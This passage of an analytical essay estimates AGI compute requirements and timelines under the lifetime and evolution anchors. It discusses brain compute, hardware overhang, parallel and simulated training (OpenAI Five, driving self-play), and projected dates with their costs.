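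Accounting for memory bandwidth also lowers the number of brains that the world's chips could run. Epoch AI (2026) puts the total memory bandwidth of the AI chips shipped since 2022 at 70 million terabytes a second. At Cannell's 10^14 bytes a second per brain, that is enough for 700,000 brains. By compute alone, the world's chips in January 2026 could run 120 million brains at 10^14 FLOP/s each.

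The lower number doesn't apply to identical copies, because a chip can fetch a weight once and use it for many copies at the same time. AI companies serve their language models this way. But agents that each keep learning from their own experience soon have different weights, so a chip has to fetch each agent's weights separately. The memory limit is therefore most severe for the kind of agent that Sutton wants to build.

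### What if the brain is far more powerful?

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, are much more pessimistic about hardware. They estimate that the brain performs 10^20 to 10^21 FLOP/s. They think the computers of 2023 were about five orders of magnitude less cost-efficient than brains and would improve by at most two within 15 years. Assuming that the algorithms exist and that AGIs learn faster than people, they give a 16% chance that running the equivalent of one person will cost less than $25 an hour by 2043.

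Nearly all of this pessimism comes from the estimate of the brain's speed. At 10^20 FLOP/s, one mind would need 125,000 H100s and cost $375,000 an hour at $3 a chip. At 10^15 FLOP/s, it would need one or two chips and cost about $4 an hour, already well below their target.

If Allyn-Feuer and Sanders are right about the brain's speed, there is no overhang. A lifetime would take 10^29 to 10^30 FLOP, at least 200 times as much as training Grok 4 took, and all the AI chips in the world could run only 30 to 320 brains. Carlsmith's central estimate of the brain's speed is at least 100,000 times lower. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders are also unsure how much computation AGI will need. They give an 80% chance that it will be within four orders of magnitude of the brain's, a range that goes down to 10^16 FLOP/s, where there would still be a large overhang.

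### Is training twenty times the cost of running, or hundreds of millions?

Raising a child to be a competent engineer at 20 takes about 20 times as much brain computation as a year of that engineer's work. Byrnes compares this with Karnofsky's suggestion that training an AI might take several hundred million times as much computation as running it for a year. Byrnes thinks Karnofsky extrapolated this from language models. Karnofsky's figure fits with Cotra's anchors. A year at 10^15 FLOP/s is 3×10^22 FLOP, so several hundred million such years come to about 10^31 FLOP, her median for the short-horizon neural network anchor.

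With Karnofsky's ratio, a developer who has just finished training an AGI owns enough hardware to run an enormous number of copies. But if the ratio is 20, the computation that trained the first AGI would run only about 20 copies for a year. Any large population of AGIs would then have to run on the overhang, meaning chips that people had bought for other purposes.

Carl Shulman, who wrote about the evolution anchor with Bostrom, argues that the gap exists because human lives are too short for brains of our size. A common rule from the Chinchilla work is that a network should train on about 20 tokens per parameter. For 10^14 synapses, that is 2×10^15 tokens, which would take about 20 million years to read at Cotra's figure of three tokens a second. Something else would have killed any early human long before then, so evolution was limited to brains that learned from very little data.

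If Shulman is right, training a brain-sized network for one human lifetime, about 10^24 FLOP, is a poor use of compute. A developer could reach the same ability with less compute by training a smaller network for longer, or could keep training a brain-sized network well past the equivalent of age 32. A run of 10^27 FLOP would give the brain-sized network a thousand lifetimes of experience, and the hardware overhang might first show up as an agent more capable than any person.

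Byrnes thinks there is some truth in this but doubts that it explains most of the gap. People often stop improving at a skill after enough practice, which would be odd if their brains had far too little training. He also sees little reason to expect the cortex to follow a scaling law that researchers fitted to a different kind of network.

### A trillion parameters on 2,000 watts

In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton and Javed say they want their own learner to be a mind with a trillion parameters that keeps learning on 20 watts, the power of a human brain. Javed says this is impossible with present technology, because just holding a trillion parameters in memory probably takes more than 20 watts, but he expects it to be feasible in five to ten years. Sutton reasons that if computers double in efficiency every 18 months, they will improve a hundredfold in ten years,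 so a learner that needs 2,000 watts today would be good enough. Javed thinks that with the right algorithm, it could already run on less.

An H100 uses 700 watts, so 2,000 watts will power about three. Three are more than fast enough at arithmetic for a trillion-parameter model to learn at ten steps a second. Learning takes roughly six operations per parameter at each step, so the model needs 6×10^13 FLOP/s, less than a tenth of what one H100 achieves in practice.

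Memory is again the problem, because a trillion weights at one byte each fill 13 H100s of 80 gigabytes. Sutton also wants a separate step size for every weight, which doubles the memory and raises the total to 25 chips drawing 17,500 watts, nearly nine times his figure. Newer chips hold more memory per watt, but not enough to close the gap. An algorithm that used only a small share of its weights at each step could keep the rest in slower memory that needs much less power. Javed may have something like this in mind, but Oak Lab hasn't built it yet.

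Sutton's rate of improvement is also faster than that of AI chips. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) reports that the energy efficiency of leading chips doubles about every 2.7 years. At that rate, efficiency would improve thirteenfold in ten years, reducing 2,000 watts to about 150. Reaching 20 watts would take 18 years, unless better algorithms or a different kind of chip cut power use faster.

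Missing the target makes little difference to the overhang, though it would matter for a robot that runs on batteries. Byrnes points out that a machine using a thousand times a brain's power would cost about $2 an hour in electricity at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. Powering even the 17,500-watt version would cost less than employing a person.

### Copying a trained agent

Each new human engineer takes another 20 years to raise, but Sutton expects developers of intelligent robots to train one and copy it, with each copy continuing to learn from where the original stopped. A developer would therefore pay for a lifetime of training only once. If that training costs $1 million and the developer deploys a million copies, it costs $1 per copy.

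Because a trained agent can be copied, a developer can also afford for most training runs to fail. It could train a hundred agents for $100 million, keep the best one and discard the rest. It could then run as many copies of that agent as its available chips allow, without paying to train each one.

The saving covers only what the copies have in common. Javed expects them to diverge, because the world contains far more than any one agent can learn. A copy that spends five years in a hospital will know different things from one that spends them in a law firm. Somebody has to pay for both five-year periods, although a second hospital could then copy the first one's agent.

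### Reasons to doubt the overhang

Cotra doubted the lifetime anchor partly because nobody had built an AGI with so little compute. Sonya Huang, a partner at Sequoia, raised a similar objection with Javed, asking why researchers weren't already more efficient if they could be. He answered that the large laboratories are stuck because a new kind of learner will do worse than existing models at first, and companies that depend on their current products can't accept that setback. He also said he doesn't see other research groups believing that such efficiency is possible.

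That may explain the behaviour of large companies, but it is less convincing for universities. An algorithm that learns as efficiently as a brain should also do unusually well at a thousandth of the size. A full run at that scale would cost about $1,000, which academics have been able to afford for years.

Cannell argues more generally that a design many times better probably doesn't exist, because evolution found similar designs for brains in several separate lineages and researchers have now rediscovered them as neural networks. He adds that video game programmers needed only a few years to get nearly all the performance out of each new generation of hardware, and that no one will ever run a modern game engine on an old Atari.

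But game programmers knew what their programs were supposed to do and could see at once whether they worked. Researchers looking for a better learner have neither advantage. Cannell estimates that training a human-level AGI would take 10^24 to 10^26 FLOP. Grok 4 used five times the top of that range, and it still can't do everything a capable person can. Either his estimate is too low, or present networks are still much less efficient than the brain. This suggests that a learner that needs so little compute is hard to find, but it doesn't suggest that such a learner would need more chips.

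A second doubt is that first versions are usually inefficient. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders give this as a reason why AGI might need much more computation than the brain. Training a first version a thousand times less efficient than a brain would take 10^27 FLOP, which only a few companies could supply. If it were a million times less efficient, training would occupy all the world's AI chips for about a year.

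Byrnes doubts that the first AGI will need one of the largest computing clusters. People run far more experiments on small clusters, so a start-up or a university group might find the new algorithm and bring it to human level on the machines it already had. Even if he is wrong and the first program is inefficient enough to need a huge cluster, that inefficiency mostly delays the hardware overhang. Once somebody makes the program ten times more efficient, the existing chips can run ten times as many copies.

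The last difficulty is that research takes many runs. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) reports that OpenAI used most of its 2024 research compute for experiments rather than final training runs, and that other labs show the same pattern. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, explains in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* that developers want to be sure they have the right algorithm before committing to a long and expensive run. The inventors of a new learner would also need compute for the runs that fail.

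If each training run takes 10^24 FLOP, a human lifetime's worth of computation, AI developers have enough hardware for many runs. OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025 and used roughly half of its computing for research that year. That half could supply about 60 lifetimes of computation a day, so a hundred full-length failures would take less than two days. A search that needed a million full lifetimes would cost $1 trillion, at $1 million each, and there would be a shortage of chips until it was over.

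## Can a lifetime of experience be had in less than a lifetime?

The lifetime anchor counts operations, but a learner also needs experience, which takes time. OpenAI Five shows how much the amounts of computation and experience can differ. According to OpenAI (2019), it had played about 45,000 years of Dota 2 in ten months by the time it beat the world champions. That is about 1,400 lifetimes of 32 years, seven times Cotra's figure, so she must have counted differently. Yet the training took about 7×10^22 FLOP, less than a tenth of the computation in one human lifetime, because the network was tiny compared with a brain.

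Whether a brain-sized learner could save time in the same way depends on how fast one copy can run, how much several copies can learn from each other's experience, and how quickly the world responds to what they do.

### How fast can one copy run?

Byrnes uses AlphaStar to estimate how long a lifetime of training would take. AlphaStar's training took 14 days and used about 10^23 FLOP, so a lifetime's 10^24 FLOP would take 140 days on the same hardware. A learner that experienced 30 years of subjective time in 140 days would run at about 80 times real time.

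AlphaStar is a generous comparison because many copies of it played at once. Its 14 days of training mostly reflect how much computation DeepMind could use in parallel, not how fast a single copy could run. Byrnes says his figure holds only if a brain-like algorithm is at least as easy to split across chips as AlphaStar was.

Splitting one mind across many chips is hard because its parts have to keep exchanging signals. AI Impacts compared brains with supercomputers on a benchmark for passing messages around a large network, and found that the machines of 2015 couldn't quite keep up with one brain in real time. If that were the limit, a 30-year upbringing would take decades. Byrnes thinks the benchmark is too pessimistic because it sends messages between random points, which are nearly always on different chips, whereas most of the brain's connections are short. If a brain were divided among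 400 chips, each would cover a cube about 13.5 millimetres wide, and most signals would stay within one chip. He estimates that the traffic between chips would be about a thousand times lower than the benchmark implies.

There must still be a limit to how fast one copy can run, however much the developer spends. Neurons respond in about a millisecond, and a message between chips takes roughly a microsecond or more. If distant parts of the network have to exchange signals at every step, the copy probably can't run much more than a thousand times faster than a person.

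Also, a faster learner saves time only on experience that can be sped up. Suppose a tenth of the 30 years has to happen in the real world, one event after another. Those three years would still take three years on any computer, while the other 27 would take four months at 80 times real time.

| Share of experience that must be real and in sequence | Total time at 80 times real time | Total time on an infinitely fast computer |
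|---|---|---|
| None | 4.5 months | 0 |
| 1% | 8 months | 3.6 months |
| 10% | 3 years 4 months | 3 years |
| 50% | 15 years 2 months | 15 years |

Three years is about 26,000 hours. Byrnes considers a similar bad case, in which an AGI can be trained only by having it spend tens of thousands of hours controlling a robot, handling objects and chatting with people. He thinks this case is highly unlikely.

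This calculation depends heavily on experiences happening one after another. A thousand robots working in parallel could collect three years of experience in about a day, if one mind could then use all of it.

### Can ten copies share an education?

Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous writer on AI, told Byrnes that the speed of a single copy matters little unless it is absurdly slow, because a developer can run many copies at once. AlphaZero learned in a few hours this way, with hundreds or thousands of copies each taking an unremarkable 0.05 seconds or so per turn.

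Byrnes posed this as a question about a developer who makes ten copies of a model with a mind like an eight-year-old's. For an hour, one copy reads a book about trucks, another watches a programme about baking, a third builds a sandcastle in virtual reality, and so on. Can the developer then combine everything the copies learned into one model that is no worse off than if it had done all ten things in turn?

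In his original estimate, Byrnes assumed that a lifetime of experience could not be had in less than a lifetime. He attributed this view to an imaginary biologist who thinks of the mind as an intricate machine that would break if anyone changed how its steps fit together. Gwern replied that the biologist was begging the question. He argued that animals can't split in two and merge again, so the fact that they don't learn this way isn't evidence that their learning algorithm rules it out. He added that anyone about to enter a maze full of deadly traps would be glad to watch other people try it first.

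Byrnes had never agreed with the biologist, and he added a note to his article that shared experience might make training faster than his worst case. He still wanted to know how much faster. Sharing might cut 30 subjective years to 15, 5, or 2, but some things have to be learned in order, such as multiplication before advanced algebra.

Gwern seems right that sharing experience would help, but the person watching the maze already knows what a blade is and why to avoid it. Ten newborns watching ten mazes would learn much less, so the saving probably depends on how much the learner already knows.

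### How many steps have to come in sequence?

Gwern's argument draws on *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training* (McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei, 2018), which developed and tested a theory of how much a neural network gains from processing more examples at once. At each training step, the network processes a batch of examples, computes a slightly different change to its weights from each one, and applies the average. This average is mostly noise when the batch is small, but a larger batch reduces the noise until, with a very large batch, the average is close to the best possible change and doubling the batch wastes computation.

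The changeover comes at roughly the gradient noise scale:

noise scale = (variance of the gradient from one example to the next) / (size of the average gradient)²

The variance here is the sum over all the network's weights. McCandlish and his co-authors also derived a trade-off between time and data:

(S/S_min − 1) × (E/E_min − 1) = 1

A run takes S sequential steps and processes E examples to reach a given level of skill. S_min is the fewest steps needed with unlimited data, and E_min is the fewest examples needed with unlimited time. The critical batch size is E_min divided by S_min, and the noise scale predicts it to within about a factor of ten.

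Suppose a task needs at least 10,000 steps and at least 10 billion examples. The critical batch size is then one million examples.

| Examples per step | Sequential steps | Total examples |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 110,000 | 11 billion |
| 1 million | 20,000 | 20 billion |
| 10 million | 11,000 | 110 billion |
| 100 million | 10,100 | 1,010 billion |

The run in the second row is 5.5 times shorter than the one in the first and uses less than twice as much data. After that, adding more and more data shortens the run very little, and no amount of hardware gets it below 10,000 steps.

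Harder tasks generally allow more parallel work. The critical batch size averaged about 900 images for CIFAR-10 and 15,000 for ImageNet, a larger and more varied collection. It was 400 to 8,000 frames for Atari games and about 3 million for a one-against-one version of Dota. McCandlish and colleagues estimated that it was probably above 8 million for the full five-a-side game. They also report that training a Dota agent doesn't take vastly more steps than training an Atari agent, even though the noise scale is about a thousand times larger, so perhaps much of the extra computation for more powerful models can run in parallel. This supports Gwern, who expects an AGI in training to use as much parallel hardware as its developer owns.

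The equation gives odd results when applied to a human lifetime, which is about a billion seconds of experience. Suppose a brain-like learner has an E_min of a billion seconds, updates itself once per second, and has a critical batch size of one million. A million copies that pooled what they learned every second could then together match a 32-year-old after 2,000 seconds (33 minutes) each. With a critical batch size of a thousand, a thousand copies would need 23 days each.

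That is hard to believe, partly because the noise scale should, in theory, start low and rise as the learner improves. Extra copies therefore help less early in training. In one-against-one Dota, for example, the critical batch size was only about 50,000 at the start. The measurements also come from ordinary neural networks that learn by following gradients. Byrnes's question is effectively what S_min is for a brain-like learner, and nobody can measure that until one exists.

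### A hundred thousand games at once

OpenAI Five is the best-documented case of this kind of parallel learning. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) explains that each game ran at about half real speed, because the same machines could then run slightly more than twice as many games. The 250 years of play a day came entirely from running many games at once, and there must have been on the order of 100,000 in progress at a time. At the peak, up to 1,536 graphics processors each contributed 1,920 moments of play to a batch, nearly three million in total.

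The team also tested how much time the large batches saved. Early in training, the system needed 2.5 times as many steps to reach a given skill level with batches of 123,000 moments as with batches of 983,000. Eight times the hardware therefore made learning 2.5 times faster. A later training run, which reached superhuman play in two months, might have taken five months with the smaller batches.

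Putting those two figures into the equation gives a critical batch size of about 270,000 for that stage of training, so an infinitely large batch would have been only 27% faster than the batch of 983,000. Berner's team suspected that large batches helped more later in training, which fits the rising noise scale, but they hadn't tuned the learning rate separately for each batch size.

The copies also had to pool their experience very often. At first, each machine played a whole game, which could last up to two hours, before sending in its data. By then the shared network had changed so much that the data was often useless or harmful. Even data a few minutes old slowed learning noticeably. In the final system, the machines sent data after every 34 seconds of game time, which took about a minute because the games ran at half speed. Pooling once an hour, as in Byrnes's example, would have been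 far too infrequent for this algorithm. Gwern answers that a learner could still use old observations to improve its model of the world, even if it couldn't use them to adjust its behaviour directly.

Large batches also mostly prevent the catastrophic forgetting that comes with learning from one example at a time. But Javed told Sequoia Capital that he doesn't want to compete with 100,000 other people over what his own copy learns. Averaging across users favors the lessons that help most of them, so the lessons that matter only to him are lost.

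If Oak Lab's algorithm works, an agent will be able to learn from a single stream of experience without forgetting, but a stream from the real world arrives only in real time. Extra hardware therefore does less to speed up Sutton and Javed's favoured way of learning than any other, unless the agent can practise in a simulation.

### Is the world too big to simulate?

Byrnes would raise an AGI on videos, books and virtual environments, all of which can be presented as fast as it can take them in, and leave practice in the physical world until the very end. He points out that people used to the real world learn to get around in virtual reality very quickly, and he expects machines raised in virtual environments to adapt quickly to the real world.

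Applying what was learned in a virtual world to the real one seems harder than the reverse, because a virtual world is usually a simplified copy. A learner who knows only the copy has never encountered what its designers left out. Videos and books can be presented at any speed, but they don't react to what the learner does, so they aren't experience in Sutton's sense.

Sutton and Javed object to simulation on principle. Under their big world hypothesis, the world is far more complex than any agent in it, if only because it contains all the other agents. Sutton told Sequoia that any simulation is "microscopic" by comparison. A simulation can't include what his interviewers are thinking, which matters to him when he talks to them about investment, or exactly how a particular robot's motors will wear. An agent therefore has to rely on approximations and keep adjusting them to the part of the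 world it is in.

*The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) gives this idea a mathematical form. It treats the agent as a small program running inside a larger computation, just as a pattern of cells can act as a computer inside Conway's Game of Life, a simple grid world. The environment always has more capacity than the agent. The paper defines a goal called interactivity, which rewards behaviour that keeps getting more complex while the agent can still predict it from its past. By this measure, an agent that stops learning always does worse than it could. In the paper's tests, standard deep networks struggled to sustain interactivity.

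The proof is a good argument for learning after deployment, but a weaker one against simulators. An agent can't contain the whole world, but it may not need to do so to learn a skill. Airlines train pilots in flight simulators that leave out nearly everything except the aircraft and the weather. The proof's conclusion also depends partly on its choice of interactivity as the goal, which rewards an agent for continuing to find new things to learn.

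*On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) contrasts the big world hypothesis with the platonic representation hypothesis of Huh and colleagues, that models trained on different data converge on the same picture of reality. If that is true, a rich enough set of simulated worlds should teach an agent enough about the real one to cope there without further training. Javed and Sutton expect the gap between agent and world to persist even as computers improve, partly because more computing power also lets an agent sense the world in finer detail, which gives it more to learn.

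When Sonya Huang of Sequoia pointed out that several self-driving companies train mostly in simulation, Javed didn't deny that it works, but asked how many engineers it had taken to build the simulator, try the car on real roads, and find and fix what was wrong. He would rather have the agent build its own simulator from experience and correct it when a prediction fails. Sutton added that something unexpected will still happen once the car is on the road. Their disagreement with the car companies is therefore partly about how much engineering labour the simulator takes. An agent that builds its own simulator can also practise at high speed, but only after gathering enough real experience to build it.

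### What driving simulators have achieved

OpenAI conceded in 2019 that collecting as much experience as its Dota agent used can be impractical outside games and simulations. As a counterexample, it cited a robotic hand that learned to turn a block entirely in simulation and then did so on real hardware. Driving is a harder test of this approach because it involves other people.

*Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues at Apple, 2025) describes Gigaflow, a simulator in which every car, lorry, cyclist and pedestrian is controlled by a copy of the same small network. A full training run covers 1.6 billion kilometres, or 9,500 years of driving, in under ten days on one machine with eight graphics processors. At the paper's price of under $5 per million kilometres, the run costs less than $8,000. Tesla's customers have driven about four times as long with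 its self-driving software, but it took them years on real roads.

Gigaflow runs at 360,000 times real time overall, but each simulated car runs slower than real time. The total is high because the system controls about 2.6 million road users at once. An individual car completes roughly one second of driving for every seven seconds of real time, and each place in the simulation accounts for only about 32 hours of driving over the whole run. That is enough for this task because a driver usually finds out within seconds or minutes whether a decision was a mistake.

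The resulting driver, which never saw any human data, beat specialised systems on three standard tests. Two of them use scenes recorded on real roads, each only 8 to 14 seconds long. In one of these two tests, it had 187 collisions in 44,097 scenes, and Cusumano-Towner and colleagues judged that it could have avoided only five. In its own simulator, it averaged 3 million kilometres between incidents. For comparison, *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025) gives about 800,000 kilometres per police-reported crash for American drivers, and as little as 24,800 per crash in San Francisco. This comparison favours Gigaflow, because the traffic around it consisted of copies of itself and the simulator supplied the position and speed of nearby cars.

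An hour of simulated driving may also teach more than an hour on a real motorway, where very little happens. A simulator can produce rare, dangerous combinations of events all day. *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026), in which the self-driving truck company PlusAI describes its own methods, notes that someone can drive for years without meeting a particular one.

Later work partly supports Javed's complaint about engineers. In *TerraZero*, Wu, Rangesh and colleagues (2026) list what was missing from Gigaflow's world, including construction zones, clusters of crashed cars and jaywalking pedestrians. They added these by hand, along with street maps from real cities. Their driver then ranked first on an ordinary test and on one of unusual situations, and it learned to drive on the left without explicit instruction. As Javed says, people had to notice what was missing, but their additions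 then worked for every later training run.

The simulators in these experiments give the driver a list of objects instead of a picture, which takes less computation. Rowe, Girgis and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving*, rendered simple images of boxes on a road, which reduced the speed to 50,000 steps a second on one processor, compared with 1.3 million for TerraZero. Reinforcement learning from images was still too slow, so they first trained a driver on object lists and had a second network learn from it. They then adapted only the second network's vision to real camera images. In a photorealistic simulator, the resulting system scored 38.5, slightly above the 38.1 scored by the best system trained on human driving, but on average it completed only half of a route.

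Two other results are less encouraging. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) tried to reproduce Gigaflow's approach but couldn't match its performance. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) warns that cars trained only with each other can settle on conventions that work well among themselves but not with human drivers, and adds a little human data to fix this. Sutton's remark about other people's minds applies here, although the human data added is much less than a lifetime of driving.

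Simulation can therefore replace most of the practice needed for driving. None of these experiments measures how much real driving the car would still need before it was safe.

### When the answer takes months

Some experience is slow to gain because actions take a long time to produce results. Suppose an agent draws up business plans, and each plan takes six months to succeed or fail. A thousand copies running a thousand businesses would produce a thousand results every six months. The extra results would make each lesson more reliable, but no copy would learn anything sooner. If the agent had to correct its approach 20 times in succession, it would need ten years. A drug company can test many compounds at once, but it can't find out in less than two years whether a drug keeps patients alive for two years.

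In the trade-off equation, the shortest possible run is S_min multiplied by the time each step takes. A run of 10,000 steps takes under three hours if each step takes a second, and about 190 years if each step has to wait a week for new results. McCandlish and colleagues expect the noise scale to be larger when rewards are rare or distant, so a developer could use more copies on such tasks, but all the copies would still have to wait for results at each step.

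An agent can avoid some of the waiting by learning from predictions, as in Sutton's temporal-difference method. OpenAI Five, for example, learned from 34-second pieces of play because part of its network estimated how well the game was going. It also performed better when Berner and colleagues trained it to look further ahead, up to the longest horizons they tried, 6 to 12 minutes. A year is about 44,000 times as long as 12 minutes. OpenAI Five could also learn to judge an unfinished game only because it had played an enormous number of finished ones, whereas an agent that has never run a business to completion has nothing to base its predictions on.

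Human records could supply some of what is missing, because hospitals and companies have already waited for the results of millions of decisions. Starting with imitation would save time as well as computation, though Sutton's objection to learning from other people's choices applies too.

### Which tasks can be speeded up?

Sutton distinguishes domains by whether the agent already has a correct model of what its actions do. A program can compute the result of each move in a board game, and the proof checker Lean can do so for each step of a mathematical proof. In nearly every other domain, the agent has to act to learn what its actions do.

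| Task | What sets the pace | Likely effect on a 30-year education |
|---|---|---|
| Games and mathematics | A program that applies the rules | Months or less, limited mainly by computing power |
| Writing code | Automatic tests, and sometimes users | Nearly as fast, where the tests capture what users want |
| Driving and controlling robots | A simulator, then real roads and machines | Months, plus a real-world stage that a fleet can share |
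| Working with people | How fast people reply | Real time for each relationship, though copies can meet many people at once |
| Running businesses and testing drugs | Outcomes that take months or years | The wait multiplied by the number of successive corrections, possibly longer than a lifetime |

These differences affect how long training takes far more than they affect the lifetime anchor's total of 10^24 FLOP. A developer can shorten training by using more computation, but only up to a point. By the trade-off equation, training at the critical batch size doubles the total to 2×10^24 FLOP. Training at ten times that size raises it to 1.1×10^25 FLOP, which would cost about $11 million at the prices assumed earlier, and brings the run within 10% of its minimum length. A learner that has to experience all 30 years in real time needs only 10^15 FLOP/s, which one or two H100s can supply. The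 hardware overhang would let a developer train thousands of such learners at once, but each would still take 30 years.

Slow training runs hinder research most, because a design mistake may not show until late in the learner's education. Byrnes expects developers to need only one or two full-length runs, because small experiments would settle most questions in advance, and he thinks they could often repair a partly trained model instead of starting again. OpenAI did this with OpenAI Five, changing the network or the game more than twenty times during training. Restarting after each major change would have taken about 40 months instead of ten. But when the team trained a new agent from scratch on the finished design, the training took two months and a fifth of the computation, and the new agent won over 98% of its games against the repaired one. Retraining the learner from scratch would take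 at least three more years if a tenth of its education had to happen in the real world, in sequence.

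## What dates follow from each anchor?

Cotra reads off a date by finding when developers can afford the required compute. If the largest training runs grow at a steady rate, the calculation is

year = starting year + log(required FLOP ÷ starting FLOP) ÷ log(growth per year)

The difficult input is the growth rate, and the one in Cotra's report turned out to be much too low.

### How fast has compute grown?

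Scott Alexander reviews the report's record in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026). His growth rates come from John Crox, who compared Cotra's forecast and Davidson's 2023 update with Epoch AI's data for 2020 to 2025. Davidson's update added the possibility that AI would speed up its own development.

| Growth per year | Cotra and Davidson | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Physical compute in the largest runs | ~2.8× | 3.6× |
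| Algorithmic efficiency | ~1.3× | 3.0× |
| Effective compute | 3.6× | 10.7× |

(The 2.8 follows from the other two figures in its column. It is a coincidence that 3.6 appears twice.)

Cotra and Davidson came close on how much companies would spend and how quickly chips would get cheaper. They ignored the possibility that training runs could also get longer. Their big mistake was assuming that algorithms would improve by 30% a year, when they actually improved by 200%.

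Cotra based her estimate of algorithmic progress mainly on a study by Hernandez and Brown, who retrained six image-recognition networks released between 2012 and 2019. The compute needed to match the oldest, AlexNet, had fallen 44-fold, halving about every 16 months. Cotra expected slower progress on a transformative model, because researchers have no simple benchmark for it to work on directly, so she lengthened the halving time to 2 to 3.5 years, depending on the anchor. The real halving time was under eight months. Alexander explains that the measured speed depends on the task. Matching AlexNet was easy by 2019, and most of the ways to reduce the compute it required had already been found, while many remained for frontier models. Cotra had warned that she had spent less time on this input than on any other.

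Alexander's estimate that physical compute grows 3.6-fold a year is roughly right, though it may be a little low. Grok 4 came out five years after GPT-3 and used about 1,700 times as much compute, which works out to 4.4-fold growth a year. Epoch AI's current figure for language models is fivefold.

The threefold gain in algorithms is much less certain. It describes language models at the sizes companies have trained, and Davidson's point about scale-dependent algorithms applies here, so the gain at 10^35 FLOP may be quite different from the gain at 10^26.

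### The calculation

The projection starts in 2020 with GPT-3's training compute, rounded down to 10^23 FLOP. Effective compute then grows by 1.03 orders of magnitude a year at the faster rate and 0.56 at the slower one. The plain lifetime figure is one order of magnitude above the starting point, and the evolution figure is 18 orders of magnitude above it.

| Requirement | FLOP | At 10.7× a year | At 3.6× a year |
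|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10^24 | 2021 | 2022 |
| Lifetime × 1,000 | 10^27 | 2024 | 2027 |
| Cotra's final lifetime median | 10^28 | 2025 | 2029 |
| Evolution | 10^41 | 2037–38 | 2052 |

Starting from GPT-3's actual 3×10^23 FLOP would make every date six to ten months earlier. If the compute requirement is off by a factor of ten, the date moves by one year at the faster rate and 1.8 years at the slower one. Alexander gives the evolution anchor as 10^45 FLOP, apparently by mistake, and using that figure would make the anchor's date only four to seven years later.

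Which column applies depends on whether the developer can use advances in training language models. Effective compute includes the gains from those advances since 2020. Someone who trains a different kind of learner, or simulates natural selection from scratch, may not be able to use any of them. Only physical compute, which grew 3.6-fold a year, would then count, so the last column would apply.

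This makes little difference for the lifetime anchor. Physical compute passed 10^24 FLOP somewhere between GPT-3 in 2020 and GPT-4 in 2023, and it is reaching 10^27 about now, if the outside guesses about Claude Mythos are right. A developer whose unfamiliar learner was a thousand times less efficient than a brain would have had to wait until 2026 or 2027 instead of 2024.

For the evolution anchor it makes a difference of about 15 years, and that is before anyone asks what the run would cost.

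### Could anyone pay for the evolution run?

The formula assumes that growth continues at the same rate until the requirement is met. Part of that growth comes from chips, whose performance per dollar improves by about 49% a year. The rest, a factor of 2.4 a year, comes mostly from companies spending more, and they can't keep increasing their spending that fast for 25 years. A company that spent $1 billion on a run in 2026 would have to spend about $5 quintillion in 2052.

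The table below assumes today's price of roughly $1 million for 10^24 FLOP and continued improvement in chips' price and energy use at present rates. The middle row follows Cotra's report, which assumed that better algorithms could eventually reduce the evolution requirement by at most five orders of magnitude, to 10^36 FLOP.

| Gains in algorithms since 2020 | Date from the formula | Physical FLOP | Cost | Electricity, at the world's present output |
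|---|---|---|---|---|
| All carry over and continue at 3× a year | 2037–38 | 5×10^32 | $8 trillion | 3 to 4 months |
| Stop at a factor of 10^5 | 2043 | 10^36 | $1,400 trillion | ~120 years |
| None carry over | 2052 | 10^41 | $4 million trillion | ~1 million years |

The world economy produces a little over $100 trillion a year. A run in the first row is barely imaginable, and only as a project for several governments. The second would cost more than a decade of the world's output, and the third would use as much energy as the Earth absorbs from sunlight in about 30 years. The date of 2052 is therefore only an extrapolation that assumes nothing stops the trend, not a forecast.

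It is more realistic to assume that nobody will ever spend more than $1 trillion on one run. If chip performance per dollar keeps improving by 49% a year, a run of 10^36 FLOP becomes affordable around 2061, though it would still use about as much electricity as the world generates in a year today. A run of 10^41 FLOP becomes affordable around 2090, but only if chips become more efficient than physics seems to allow. By Landauer's principle, which sets the minimum energy needed to erase a bit, 10^41 FLOP takes at least 3×10^22 joules at room temperature with 100 bit erasures per FLOP. That is more than 250 years of the world's present electricity supply.

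The evolution anchor gives a date in the late 2030s only if most of the progress on language models also reduces the compute needed to search for new learners. Some of it might, because faster ways to train a network would help any search that trains networks in its inner loop. But a threefold gain every year for 17 years is a factor of about 10^8, and Cotra thought this anchor could gain only a factor of 10^5 in the whole century. If she was right, the date moves to the 2060s or later. A developer whose search was 10^8 times more efficient than natural selection also wouldn't really be following the evolution anchor.

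### What does a date in the past mean?

The lifetime anchor's dates have come and gone without AGI, but nobody has yet run the kind of algorithm that the anchor assumes. Compute has simply stopped being what developers on this route are waiting for. The date of AGI is now

date of discovery + time to build tools and scale up + length of the training run

Growth rates don't help estimate the first term. Byrnes estimates the second from the history of deep learning. AlexNet appeared in 2012, and the software libraries TensorFlow and PyTorch and Google's first specialised chips followed over the next few years. By 2019, seven years after AlexNet, OpenAI had trained GPT-2, which has over a billion parameters. Byrnes thinks a new learner could inherit much of what the field built, including the data centres, trained engineers, and companies used to spending millions of dollars on one model, so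 he guesses that the second term is three to six years.

He wrote that in 2021, and parts of it now look too slow. AI agents do much of the programming in this stage, so a year or two seems possible. But an unusual learning algorithm might run badly on chips designed to multiply large matrices, and new chips take years to design and manufacture.

Byrnes thinks there is at least about a 25% chance that training would add less than five years. The time depends on how much of the learner's experience has to come from the real world. With a one-year training run, an algorithm discovered in 2030 would lead to AGI between 2034 and 2037 on his original figures, or in 2032 or 2033 if AI shortens the engineering to a year or two. If the algorithm were discovered in 2050, these dates would all be 20 years later, regardless of changes in chip prices.

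### Could AI find the missing algorithm?

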